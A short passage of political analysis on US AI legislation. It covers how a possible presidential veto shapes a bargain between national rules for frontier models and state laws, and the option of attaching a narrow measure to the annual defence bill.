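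This gives limited-government Republicans more influence than their party's losses suggest. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the veto threat as a chance to pass a light-touch bill. In one possible bargain, Republicans would get a single national rule for frontier models, Democrats would get federal duties strong enough to justify it, and states would keep their laws on children and other local uses. A bill that also covered chatbots, jobs and data centres would please more Democrats but would be easier for Trump to veto.

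Congress could also attach a narrow measure to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto. Supporters of the moratorium tried this in late 2025 and failed. But when Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits, both houses overrode him with large Republican support.
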